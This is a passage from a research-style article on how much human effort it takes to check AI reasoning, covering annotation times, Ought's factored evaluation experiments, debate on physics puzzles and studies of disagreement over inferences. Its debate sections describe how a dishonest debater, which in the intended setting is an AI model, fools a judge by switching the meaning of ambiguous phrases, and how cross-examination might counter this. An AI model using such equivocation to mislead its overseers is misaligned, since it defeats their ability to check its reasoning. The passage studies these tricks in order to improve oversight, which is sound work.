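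Recchia and colleagues write that accurate labels for errors in long reasoning are "expensive and time-consuming to produce", and that researchers have therefore mostly measured whether a judge accepts or rejects a whole solution, without checking that the judge found the real problem. Experts have to read every sentence to locate errors, and the CELS reviewers often consulted the internet and sometimes asked colleagues for a second opinion.

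Much of this work also produces no usable label. The researchers excluded 890 of the 4,843 CELS sentences because of disagreement, although at least two experts had reviewed each one. They also set aside 97 of the medical questions because neither clinician had chosen the official answer. At 29 minutes per clinician, each question took about 58 minutes to review. Including the time spent on the excluded questions, each of the 222 usable ones took about 83 minutes.

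### Inference steps without a stopwatch

Some medical studies come closer to checking single inferences. Zheng and colleagues had 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals review reasoning chains in which language models had planted errors, such as a missing safety check or a skipped prerequisite. In a subset of 1,000 questions, two physicians independently labelled 5,763 steps and agreed on 84.7% of them (kappa 0.69). A verifier model trained on the reviewed data detected a share of flawed steps 6.55 percentage points higher than one trained without the physicians' review, and its false alarm rate on sound chains was 2.1% rather than 5.6%.

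The physicians and the CELS reviewers both marked a step as wrong whether it stated a falsehood or drew a bad conclusion. Even a precise time for their work would therefore include both checking facts and checking inferences.

*ER-Reason* (2025) includes a task much closer to a pure inference check. Two emergency physicians read a case and judged how far each new piece of evidence, such as a scan or a laboratory result, raised or lowered the likelihood of a diagnosis. They used a five-point scale from -2 to +2 and gave exactly the same score 52.6% of the time. Their ratings for the final diagnosis still correlated at 0.77, so they often agreed on the direction and disagreed on the strength. A label of "correct" or "incorrect" would not capture disagreement about strength, which matters a great deal when a conclusion rests on several pieces of weak evidence.

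For *MedPAIR* (2025), 36 trainee physicians marked which sentences in a patient's case were relevant to an exam question. They took an average of 3.28 minutes per question, with a standard deviation of 3.41 minutes. Deciding which premises matter is a necessary part of checking an inference, but the trainees didn't have to judge whether a conclusion followed from them.

There is no published figure for how many minutes an organisation should allow to check whether a conclusion about the world follows from its premises.

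### Setting these times beside the mathematical ones

The table converts the published figures to the time and cost of one reviewer's work on one unit.

| Study | Unit checked | Minutes | Cost | Reviewer | Sources | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | One fact in a biography | 0.2 to 0.6 | $0.10 to $0.15 | Freelancers | Wikipedia | 88% to 96% |
| *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* | One fact in a paragraph | 0.1 to 0.2 | $0.10 | Freelancers with fact-checking experience | – | 74% to 85% |
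| Niwa and colleagues | One claim from an AI answer | 3 | $2.50 | Professional annotators | Up to ten preselected pages | 94% when rechecked from the chosen passage |
| *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* | One verdict on a news article | 4 | – | 22 participants | Checking tools | – |
| Jung and colleagues | One medical fact | 6 | – | Doctors | One systematic review | 69% |
| *Decide less, communicate more* | One medical claim | 20 | $7 to $12 | Medical experts | Ten abstracts in the final round | Low |
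| Recchia and colleagues | One medical question and an AI answer | 29 | – | Clinicians | Web | 61% |

The times in the first four rows aren't comparable with the 9.7 minutes that the Salesforce annotators took to label one mathematical step. The annotators in those rows looked for a source that confirmed or contradicted a statement, whereas the mathematicians had to work out whether one line justified the next. The difference in times shows that looking something up is quicker than following an argument, but it doesn't show that biography and news are easier to oversee than mathematics.

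The 29 minutes per medical question can reasonably be compared with the 90 minutes of first annotation per mathematical solution, because in both cases a qualified person with internet access assessed a long AI-written answer to a hard problem. But the mathematicians had official solutions and labelled about nine steps each, while the clinicians had no answer key and wrote a general critique. Another clinician also often disputed the clinicians' verdicts, so their shorter time isn't evidence that medicine takes less time to check to the same standard.

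The Japanese annotators in the work of Niwa and colleagues took three minutes per claim, and the Peking University undergraduates took three minutes per proof, but both groups judged many items on the same problem. The Japanese annotators saw about 23 claims for each question, so a reviewer who received only one of those claims would probably need longer.

Before considering the inference in the stone-tool step, a reviewer would have to confirm that the excavators found the tools in the layer and that the layer is two million years old. At 3 to 20 minutes per fact, that would take one person 6 to 40 minutes. The lower figure assumes that someone has already found the right pages. The reviewer would then have to decide whether the tools could have reached the layer later, which these times don't include.

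## Can people judge a step when they see only that step?

Most of the people in the studies so far could read the text around the step they were judging. In factored evaluation, reviewers see only the step itself. A reviewer of the stone-tool inference would get two premises and a conclusion, without the excavation report they came from. Ought spent much of 2019 testing whether people could judge steps without that context, using texts that anyone can understand.

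### A reading game with hidden text

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an early version. A judge had to work out what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong but plausible one, though neither could lie about quotations from the review. The judge could ask them up to six questions before choosing. Each question produced a new pair of answers, and a different judge chose between those in the same way, until a judge could choose without asking anything.

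After several months, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. One problem was the amount of work. In an extreme case, 22 participants spent more than two months on 195 assignments across 42 subquestions without settling the original question about one review. Ought then tried a variant in which the experts agreed to explore a single branch of questions and concede the rest, much as Alice and Bob follow only one half of the number range at each stage of the prime-counting debate.

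The other problem was that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, and a single mistake could let the dishonest expert win. Ought therefore began giving the same subtask to several people and combining their answers. It also stopped relying on participants to invent good questions, because their tactics tended to suit only the rules of the game.

### The January 2020 experiment

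For its next experiment, Ought had experts write the whole argument in advance, so that participants only had to judge it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a main claim about it that the expert considered at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then wrote subclaims to support the main claim, even when it was false, and chose quotations to support each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations.

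In what Ought called a depth-two argument, each participant saw one step. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was given the quotations. In the depth-one version, quotations supported the main claim directly, so there was only one step. At depth zero, participants saw the main claim and no evidence.

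The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgements. Of these, 1,552 were on the 207 steps at depth two, or about 7.5 per step and 32 per argument.

To turn these probabilities into a verdict, Ought needed two settings. The first was a percentile. If four people give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile of their judgements is 17.5%, so a low percentile gives more weight to the sceptics. The second was a threshold that this number had to exceed. The argument passed only if every step did:

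**Accept the argument if, for every step, the chosen percentile of the judgements > the threshold**

Ought called this a "weakest-link" rule. It suits an argument in which every step is necessary, because one bad step then leaves the conclusion unsupported. Under this rule, reviewers can also reject a sound argument by wrongly rejecting one step, and a longer argument gives them more chances to do so.

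### Accuracy depended on the settings

The method classified 55% of the arguments correctly at depth zero, 65% at depth one and 69% at depth two. Rejecting every argument would have been right 51% of the time, because about half of the main claims were false. Ought also chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. These fitted settings gave 55% accuracy at depth zero even though participants there had no evidence and were right about only 20 of 51 claims when they had to guess outright.

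The increase from 65% to 69% is tiny, from 33 correct verdicts out of 51 to 34 out of 49. The totals differ because the published counts for the two shallower versions include two extra arguments. Ought did not claim that depth two was better than depth one. With 49 arguments, chance alone could move an accuracy of 69% by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

Other settings did worse. The counts below follow from the rates that Ought published for depth two.

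| Percentile | Threshold | False claims accepted (of 25) | True claims rejected (of 24) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 1 | 14 | 69% |
| 1st | 29% | 1 | 15 | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 8 | 12 | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 4 | 18 | 55% |
| Reject everything | – | 0 | 24 | 51% |

With seven or eight judgements per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgement. Under the best setting, one participant who gave one step a probability well below 23% could therefore make the method reject the whole argument, whatever the other 31 judgements were. This setting rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also more than half of the true ones. An overseer who mainly wants to keep out false claims might accept that, but would have to collect about 32 judgements on each sound argument that the method then rejected.

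The setting would also be hard to reuse. The same percentile and threshold would reject more arguments if more people judged each step, because the lowest of 15 judgements will usually be lower than the lowest of seven. Ought did not keep the number of judgements per step the same in its own experiment.

### Disagreement about the same step

Participants often gave widely differing probabilities for the same step. Ought had expected only occasional errors, which several judgements per step would smooth out. The average judgement was above 50% for most steps, including steps leading to claims that the experts had written as false. Some true claims seemed obviously true to everyone, but no false claim seemed obviously false to everyone.

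This helps explain why the settings that relied on the most sceptical person's answer did best. Most participants typically found a false claim plausible while a few noticed a problem, and averaging their answers would have hidden those few doubts. But the sceptics were not reliably right, since the same settings also rejected many true claims.

Even the weakest steps in arguments for false claims often looked acceptable. Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgements for each step. By that measure, nine of the 25 arguments for false claims had a step below 25%, as did one of the arguments for true claims.

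Ought took the disagreement as a sign that the task was not clear enough, and suggested trying something simpler first, such as arguments about arithmetic. Some of the spread may also come from people using the scale differently, since one person's 60% can express as much confidence as another's 80%.

### Why false claims got through

For a closer look at the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Under this setting it listed nine false positives, meaning false claims that the method accepted, and twelve false negatives, meaning true claims that it rejected. These are misses and false alarms about whole arguments. (The accuracy that Ought published for the same setting implies eight false positives, so one of the two figures is slightly off.)

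In eight of the nine false positives, participants missed that part of a claim had no evidence behind it. Eight also contained a step that was too complex. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three, and the main claim was not clearly false in three.

One false claim, simplified here, was that the film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A reader who sees only these lines will probably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the rest of the review makes this fairly clear, for example by mentioning that one is a college graduate. But the relevant remarks were scattered, and the rebuttal could quote only about 200 characters.

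Ought described the pattern with two probabilities, where S is the false claim, q is the quotation and t is the full text:

**P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1**

A participant who saw only q and answered 60% gave a reasonable answer to the question they were shown. The error came from dividing up the text, so more careful reviewers would not have removed it. The same could happen with the stone tools. If the excavation report mentions animal burrows near the find, a reviewer who sees only the premises about the layer won't know about the burrows unless someone who has read the report includes them in the step.

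In another case, the fault was visible in the step itself. The claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's political statements, its criticism of Chinese communism, its politically charged reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None of them established that the politics were what excited the reviewer, who actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Participants missed the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because the review contained no passage to quote saying that the claim did not follow from the subclaims.

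Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations and making individual steps simpler, but had not tried either change. Both would take more human effort, because explanations would give reviewers more to read and simpler steps require larger arguments.

### Why true claims failed

Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed substantially to eight of the twelve false negatives. In three cases an expert had written an overly specific subclaim, which can give reviewers a good reason to reject a step even though the main claim is true. Five of the main claims were not clearly true.

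In six cases, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small argument. One review has a paragraph about a woman called Ruth, who meets an old racist at work, a driver whose truck spews smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. Someone who reads the whole paragraph can tell at once that the critic likes the film. An expert has trouble proving this with short quotations because no single sentence shows it.

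These cases make it hard to tell from the experiment how well people judge individual steps. The experts recorded whether each claim was true, not whether the quotations shown to participants supported it. A participant who rejected an overstated subclaim may have judged the step correctly and still added to the false negatives, and one who accepted the high-school claim may also have judged correctly. The 69% therefore reflects the combined effect of experts, quotations, reviewers and settings, and the share of steps that participants judged correctly is unknown.

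### What removing the context costs

Ought did not publish how long each judgement took. Each participant had to read a few hundred characters, choose a probability and write an explanation. If this took only a minute, which is optimistic, the 32 judgements for each argument would take about half an hour. An ordinary reader takes around four minutes to read a review of about 5,000 characters. Splitting the work would then use about eight times as much human time as reading the review, not counting the time two experts spent building the argument and its rebuttals.

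The comparison is slightly unfair to factored evaluation, which is meant for material that nobody has the time or knowledge to read in full. The number of judgements depends on the size of the argument, so a four-step argument about a book would take no more judgements than one about a review. But Ought found that four steps were too few to convey some points in a one-page review, so a reliable argument about a book would probably need many more.

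The experiment also had no group of participants who judged the same arguments with all the steps in view, so we can't tell how much seeing only one step reduced accuracy. The arguments might have confused even people who saw everything except the review.

Several features of the design should have made the task easier than oversight would be. The same expert chose a claim and wrote the argument for it, and was told to pick claims that suited a depth-two argument. These experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. The claims stayed close to the text and needed no specialist knowledge. But participants had tight length limits, and Ought changed its instructions slightly during the experiment, so a better-run version could do better on the same reviews.

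The isolation was also incomplete, because the pool of participants was small and many of them judged more than one step of the same argument. Ought avoided this where it could, and asked people whether earlier steps had influenced them so that it could exclude the affected judgements. This check would miss any influence that people didn't notice.

### Passing a problem from person to person

An earlier experiment shows that people working with little context also need time to reconstruct it. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe a game they ran between September and November 2018, with input from the Ought team. Volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and code. Each person had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem.

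In total, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem of this kind. The time was spread unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people, so many of the unsolved problems were abandoned early. Goldhaber and Evans had not run a rigorous comparison, so they concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

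The players could see the whole problem and everything earlier players had written, so only the time limit restricted what they could take in. One player recalled, in a comment on the write-up, that some problems came with ten pages of notes, which took the full ten minutes to read. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that could be done without understanding the rest.

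Finding mistakes depended more on understanding the whole problem. The longest chain had 41 players and took nearly seven hours of work, but a one-line bug was still in the code at the end. Goldhaber and Evans attribute this to the difficulty of finding the bug within ten minutes in a large, complex problem. The players were trying to solve the problem and nobody had asked them to inspect each line, so this is weak evidence about dedicated reviewers. It does suggest that ten minutes may be too short to check a line when the reviewer must first understand what the rest of the work is for.

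### Later tests

Ought had planned to show that accuracy improves as arguments get deeper, and eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. Instead, it ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to software for forecasting and research. Owain Evans announced the results in a 2020 forum post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A commenter, Wei Dai, found them not very conclusive and asked whether these experiments were the last. The later posts on LessWrong's *Ought* page include the relay write-up but no further experiment of this kind, and nobody else appears to have published a replication.

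In a later forum reply, Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of the researchers on the experiment, named Sam Bowman at New York University and Alex Gray at OpenAI as people who wanted to continue the work. The closest later result is a debate experiment by Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues at New York University, summarised in the slides *alignment workshop 2023* (2023). Judges answered questions about a story but could read only short excerpts that the debaters selected. They were right 84% of the time, and did better than judges who heard from a single adviser.

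These judges had about as little access to the text as Ought's participants, but they followed a whole debate, so they could connect one point with another. The debaters were also experienced, mostly from the university's competitive debating team, and the project took many months of intensive work. The 84% isn't directly comparable to Ought's 69%, because the texts, the questions and the skill of the people making the arguments all differed. But the result shows that people can often reach the right answer without reading the source when skilled opponents choose what they see and they can follow the argument from start to finish.

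## How much work does it take to settle what the words in a step mean?

In Ought's experiment, participants accepted a false claim about high-school activists partly because they took the word "kids" literally. Researchers at OpenAI had a similar problem in the second half of 2019, when they tested debate on physics puzzles. Their judges could read the whole debate, not just one step, but struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered. A dishonest debater could often avoid being caught by changing what a phrase meant partway through.

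### Physics puzzles and a dishonest expert

In the debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, two people who understood a problem acted as the debaters. The honest one defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge knew less physics than either debater. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. In one, the reader has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

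Choosing the puzzles already took some work to settle what the words meant. While preparing the case for a wrong answer, the researchers sometimes noticed that the question left something unspecified and that the "wrong" answer was quite defensible.

At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. The workers hurried, so the researchers switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour. Barnes and colleagues give no accuracy rate for these debates, so we can't tell how much an hour of a capable person's time improved the verdicts.

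They then set a target for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding. They chose a high target because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, and because they could quickly see whether a debate format was close to meeting it.

In free-form debate, the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or steer back to the most compelling part of the case, so the researchers imposed a structure. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and then object to each other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate mainly on the last round. Each debater has 250 characters per round for the argument, about 40 words, and another 250 for objections. An unfamiliar concept is hard to define in 40 words,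 and the new format made this problem much more visible.

### What "the iceberg's displacement" can mean

In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floated in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. Displacement is the amount of water that an object pushes aside, which sounds precise enough. But Barnes and colleagues list several things that "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean:

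- "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, or the ice together with the air inside it.
- "Displacement" can mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. The second amount is larger, because it includes the space that the trapped air takes up below the waterline.
- "Weight" can mean mass times gravity, or the actual downward force, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little.
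- The iceberg displaces air as well as water, and the phrase could refer to either or both.

These choices combine into as many as 18 readings, some of them far-fetched. Settling every choice would take at least five yes-or-no questions. Most of the readings don't affect whether the water spills, but a judge who doesn't understand displacement cannot tell which ones do.

An example with invented numbers shows why the first choice matters. Suppose that 80 litres of ice and 10 litres of trapped air lie below the waterline. The air weighs almost nothing, so after it escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg must still push aside 90 litres of water to float. It sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the waterline. The ice alone now displaces 90 litres instead of 80, so the dishonest debater's claim is true if "the iceberg" means the ice. But the ice and air together already displaced 90 litres,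 so the water level doesn't change and nothing spills.

The dishonest debater says that "the iceberg" meant the ice if the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, and the whole object if the honest debater disputes that the water spills over. The judge concentrates on whichever dispute comes last, where the defence looks reasonable.

The honest debater can try to point out the switch. Barnes and colleagues suggest replying that the opponent first relied on a rise in the total displacement and now defends only a rise for the ice. Their wording takes about 220 of the 250 characters, which leaves no room to explain why the two amounts differ. They found that such replies did not work reliably, and they expected more trouble with concepts less familiar than volume.

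A longer limit might help, since a judge reading at an ordinary speed reads 250 characters in about 12 seconds. But the judges in the earlier free-form debates had plenty of time, and the dishonest debaters still avoided being caught.

### True on one reading, useful on another

Barnes and colleagues describe the general pattern with two claims. The dishonest debater says that X is true and that X implies Y, where X has two reasonable readings:

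**X1 is true but does not imply Y. X2 implies Y but is false.**

The debater defends "X is true" by pointing to X1 and "X implies Y" by pointing to X2. The same trick works in the prime-counting debate, where it seems as if it shouldn't. In their example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four, and supports this by saying two of them lie "between 5 and 10". The table shows these two cases and a version of the stone-tool argument.

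| Claim X | Conclusion Y | X1, the reading that holds up | X2, the reading that Y needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The iceberg's displacement increases | The water spills over | The ice alone displaces more | The ice and air together displace more |
| There are two primes between 5 and 10 | With the three primes up to 5, there are five up to 10 | 5 and 7, which counts 5 twice | Two primes above 5, but there is only 7 |
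| The tools are two million years old | People were making tools two million years ago | The tools came to rest in the sediment then | Somebody made the tools then |

In the last row, X1 does not imply Y because a river could have carried in tools that were already ancient. X2 may be true, but the age of the layer does not establish it.

If a step has only two readings, an honest debater can ask which one the opponent means. The problem is serious when nobody can pin down what X means within the amount of text the judge can read, because at least two readings always remain. The judge can't simply penalise ambiguity, since the honest debater will also say ambiguous things.

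Barnes and colleagues make the same point about computation. A dishonest debater claims that a very long calculation ends in a certain state (the complete contents of the computer's memory). If the debaters can write out each intermediate state in full, they can halve the calculation repeatedly until one false step remains, as Alice and Bob do with their range of numbers. If the states are too long for the judge to read, the debaters must use short descriptions instead. A description of the midpoint may then have some readings that fit the first half and others that fit the second, but none that fits both. The number of readings can grow exponentially with the size of the state, so the honest debater can't work out which half to attack by asking a manageable number of questions.

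Factored evaluation can produce this error even when reviewers are honest and judge sensibly. Suppose one reviewer judges whether X is true and another judges whether X implies Y, and neither sees the other's step. If each picks the more charitable reading of X, both accept and the false conclusion passes. Even if they choose between the two readings at random, both steps pass a quarter of the time. Adding reviewers to each step does not help unless they all use the same definition.

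### Committing a debater to one meaning

Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination the most promising remedy. Whenever a debater makes a claim, the organisers save a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose whichever reading is convenient. Saving a copy is easy when the debater is an AI model.

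Each question and each answer can be up to 200 characters long. The opponent may ask about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. The questioning takes place outside the debate, so the judge reads only the exchange the opponent quotes, which takes about 20 seconds.

In the iceberg example, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater disputes the conclusion, because an increase in the ice's displacement does not mean that the total displacement increases. If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes. If the copy gives a different answer when asked again, the honest debater can quote the contradiction. If it refuses to answer, the honest debater rephrases the question and, if that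 fails, shows the judge the evasion.

Human debaters have no copies, so Barnes and colleagues proposed that when a debater gives an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, both sides should go back to that statement, settle its meaning and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a debater who is losing could keep sending the debate back. They also suggested teams of two, with one member of each team outside the room to stand in for the copy, but they had not tested this.

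*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a simpler team version in which the teammate reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answers the question. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean.

Debaters can also disagree about what the puzzle means. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a "question-definer", a person with about as much physics as the judge, who answers questions about the wording. The definer can read other puzzles from the same set but does not see the debate or the answer. They thought some ambiguity might remain even after a long explanation of the question. They also stopped asking judges whether a claim was true, since that is often unclear, and asked which of two answers was better.

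One short puzzle requires six people: two debaters, two teammates, a judge and a definer. If AI models played the debaters and teammates, it would still require two people.

Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination, or that a dishonest debater might use cross-examination to force a draw. They also worried about its effect on training, because it rewards a model for being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with others.

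In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said she thought that changes to the rules had fixed the ambiguity problem but not the problem of obfuscated arguments. She also called "experiments" a slightly strong word for work that had been closer to "fiddling around" with people who played the part of models. The project published no comparison of judges' accuracy with and without cross-examination, so the case for cross-examination rests on the theory, a few worked examples and its designers' judgement.

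### When nobody is trying to mislead

People also disagree about whether a conclusion follows when no one is exploiting the wording. Language researchers have studied this through a task called natural language inference. A reader takes one sentence, the premise, as true and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). This is about the smallest inference check there is, with one premise, one conclusion and no facts to look up.

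Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked 50 people on Mechanical Turk to judge each of 500 such pairs, none of which had a sentence longer than 20 words. Participants moved a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was. Removing unreliable workers and unusable pairs left 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each.

They then tested whether the disagreement was just noise, in which case the judgements for each pair should cluster around one value. For each pair, they fitted one model that allowed only a single cluster and another that allowed several, and checked which better predicted ten judgements they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster, but in 20% of pairs a second cluster accounted for more than a fifth of the judgements. The second cluster generally helped to predict the held-back judgements too, which it would not do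 if the split came from careless clicking.

Some of the disagreements were about the meaning of one word, such as whether swatting must be forceful or whether "confess that" implies that the confession is true.

A small panel would miss many of these splits. If 70% of people read a step one way and 30% another, three reviewers will all agree about 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), hiding the split. With ten reviewers, the chance of unanimity falls to about 3%, but one or two dissenting verdicts could also be careless mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used dozens of judgements per pair to tell lasting splits from noise. They paid $0.30 per 20 pairs, so 50 judgements of one pair cost only 75 cents, but 50 judgements from archaeologists would cost far more.

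People disagreed more when they had more context. In a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people the same inference as two single words, as two sentences, or as a full paragraph followed by a sentence. The average variance of the judgements was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For instance, readers generally agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". But after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought the text ruled out picnicking and a smaller group thought it left the matter open.

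Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase in variance. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's measure of separate clusters is less affected by tiredness, and it rose from words to sentences but barely changed from sentences to paragraphs. They call the result preliminary.

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, found something similar with pictures. Five people judged 225 hypotheses against a written caption, and later against the photograph it described. All five agreed on 105 hypotheses with the caption and on 92 with the photograph. With the photograph, disagreement fell for 63 hypotheses and rose for 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. Ordinary sentences might cause less disagreement, because the researchers had picked captions that left the hypothesis open and balanced the sample so that many verdicts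 would change with the photograph.

These results are compatible with Ought's finding that participants went wrong because they could not see the rest of a review. In that study, the hidden text would have changed the right answer, but extra text can also give readers more to interpret differently.

Low confidence was only a weak sign of disagreement. When the five people in the photograph study split three to two, they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they all agreed. Reviewers who feel fairly sure will have little reason to ask what a word means.

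### What remains after someone supplies definitions

Disagreement about an inference has several causes, and definitions address only some of them. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) distinguishes ambiguous sentences, unclear instructions and differences between the people judging. Clearer instructions can settle questions such as whether "you wake up and decide to walk" refers to a decision made at home or halfway to the subway, but not whether an organisation that "hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people" has a waiting list, because the sentence leaves that open. There is no established method for telling these causes apart in a set of verdicts.

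*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also separates mistakes, which better training and guidelines can reduce, from disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or subjectivity. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) builds this distinction into a statistical model in which people can differ in which label they believe is right and in how consistently their labels match that belief.

The most direct measurement comes from *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They collected premise and hypothesis pairs containing a sentence with more than one plausible meaning, and linguists rewrote that sentence once for each meaning. Nine crowdworkers judged the original pair, looked at the possible meanings, and then judged each rewritten pair.

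One premise was "John and Anna are married", and the hypothesis was that they are not a couple. Five workers called the original pair neutral and four called it a contradiction. When the premise was that the two were married to each other, all nine saw a contradiction. When it was only that both were married, seven chose neutral, but two thought it followed that they were not a couple. Even with the ambiguity removed, the workers disagreed about how much to infer from this second version.

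Across the ambiguous examples, Fleiss' kappa, the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for larger groups, rose from 0.12 to 0.67. To translate this into how often two reviewers differ:

**Share of pairs of verdicts that differ = (1 − kappa) × (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

With three labels, chance agreement is at least one third, so two workers disagreed at most 59% of the time before the rewriting and at most 22% afterwards. Definitions therefore removed roughly three-fifths of the disagreement. Reviewers who only had to say whether the conclusion followed would disagree less often, because a split between "neutral" and "contradiction" would no longer count as a disagreement.

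The remaining disagreement could be higher or lower in a real argument. Liu and colleagues chose short examples for their ambiguity, and the workers had just seen the possible meanings side by side, which made the differences easy to spot. Workers also accepted readings generously. They marked the linguists' rewrites as possible meanings 97% of the time, but also accepted 47% of the machine-made paraphrases included as distractors. Some of those paraphrases may have been faithful.

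Supplying the definitions took skilled work. For most of the dataset, two linguistics students independently identified the meanings of each example and wrote the rewrites. One of the researchers then combined their answers, sometimes adding meanings that both had missed. Of the 2,616 examples the students examined, 1,503 were kept. When four of the researchers labelled the same 50 examples, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 depending on the label, so even the people who settled the meanings often disagreed about which verdicts were possible.

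A reviewer also has to judge the step separately under each possible meaning. A step containing one word with two readings needs two verdicts, and a step with three such words can need eight, unless someone who understands the whole argument can say which readings the author intended. Nobody appears to have timed this work on technical arguments in a field such as archaeology or medicine, or measured how much reviewers still disagree afterward.

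## What does it take to teach a reviewer the concepts behind a step?

A reviewer can know what every word in a step means and still be unable to judge it. In the iceberg debate, a judge might know what "displacement" means but not that a floating object pushes aside exactly its own weight of water, which is the fact the puzzle depends on. To check a step, a reviewer must be able to apply its concepts to a new case, and learning to do that takes longer than reading a definition.

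### Why an expert's argument can be short

A physicist can solve the iceberg puzzle with that fact about floating objects and the fact that letting out the trapped air barely changes the iceberg's weight. If the reviewer doubts the first fact, the physicist has to explain why water pressure increases with depth, why this pushes the iceberg upward, and why the push equals the weight of the displaced water. Any of these explanations could raise further questions.

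Barnes and Christiano argued more generally in December 2020 that an expert's concepts make an argument compact, and that without them the same argument can become very long. They thought experts can justifiably be 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step.

When Barnes and Christiano tried to write honest arguments about physics puzzles, the arguments quickly grew long. One had about 30 statements when less than half of it was written out, so the full version would have had more than 60. At one minute per statement, checking them all would take over an hour, for a puzzle that involves little calculation. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about the final statements to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano called probably unreasonable.

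A reader of their post suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument in language the judge understands and then quote from each other's text. Barnes replied that this would work only if the argument is short enough to write down.

Some concepts are hard to explain at any length, because the expert trusts them from experience and never derived them from simpler principles. Barnes gave the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will be messier than another. She thought debate probably doesn't work very well for knowledge people gain by finding patterns in data. In the stone-tool case, an archaeologist who has dug many trenches might see from the colour and texture of the soil that something disturbed it, but be unable to list the signs. A reviewer could test that archaeologist's record on sites where the answer is known, but could not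 check the judgement by reading it.

Barnes and Christiano based their argument on a few puzzles and did not measure how long it takes to teach a concept. Their examples give a reason to expect that teaching takes a long time in some fields, but they don't show how long.

### Teaching with examples

Knowledge that comes from experience can sometimes be passed on through well-chosen examples. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tried to teach four chess grandmasters concepts extracted from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The grandmasters first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the moves AlphaZero chose in the same puzzles and the continuations it had calculated, without any definitions or chains of reasons. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

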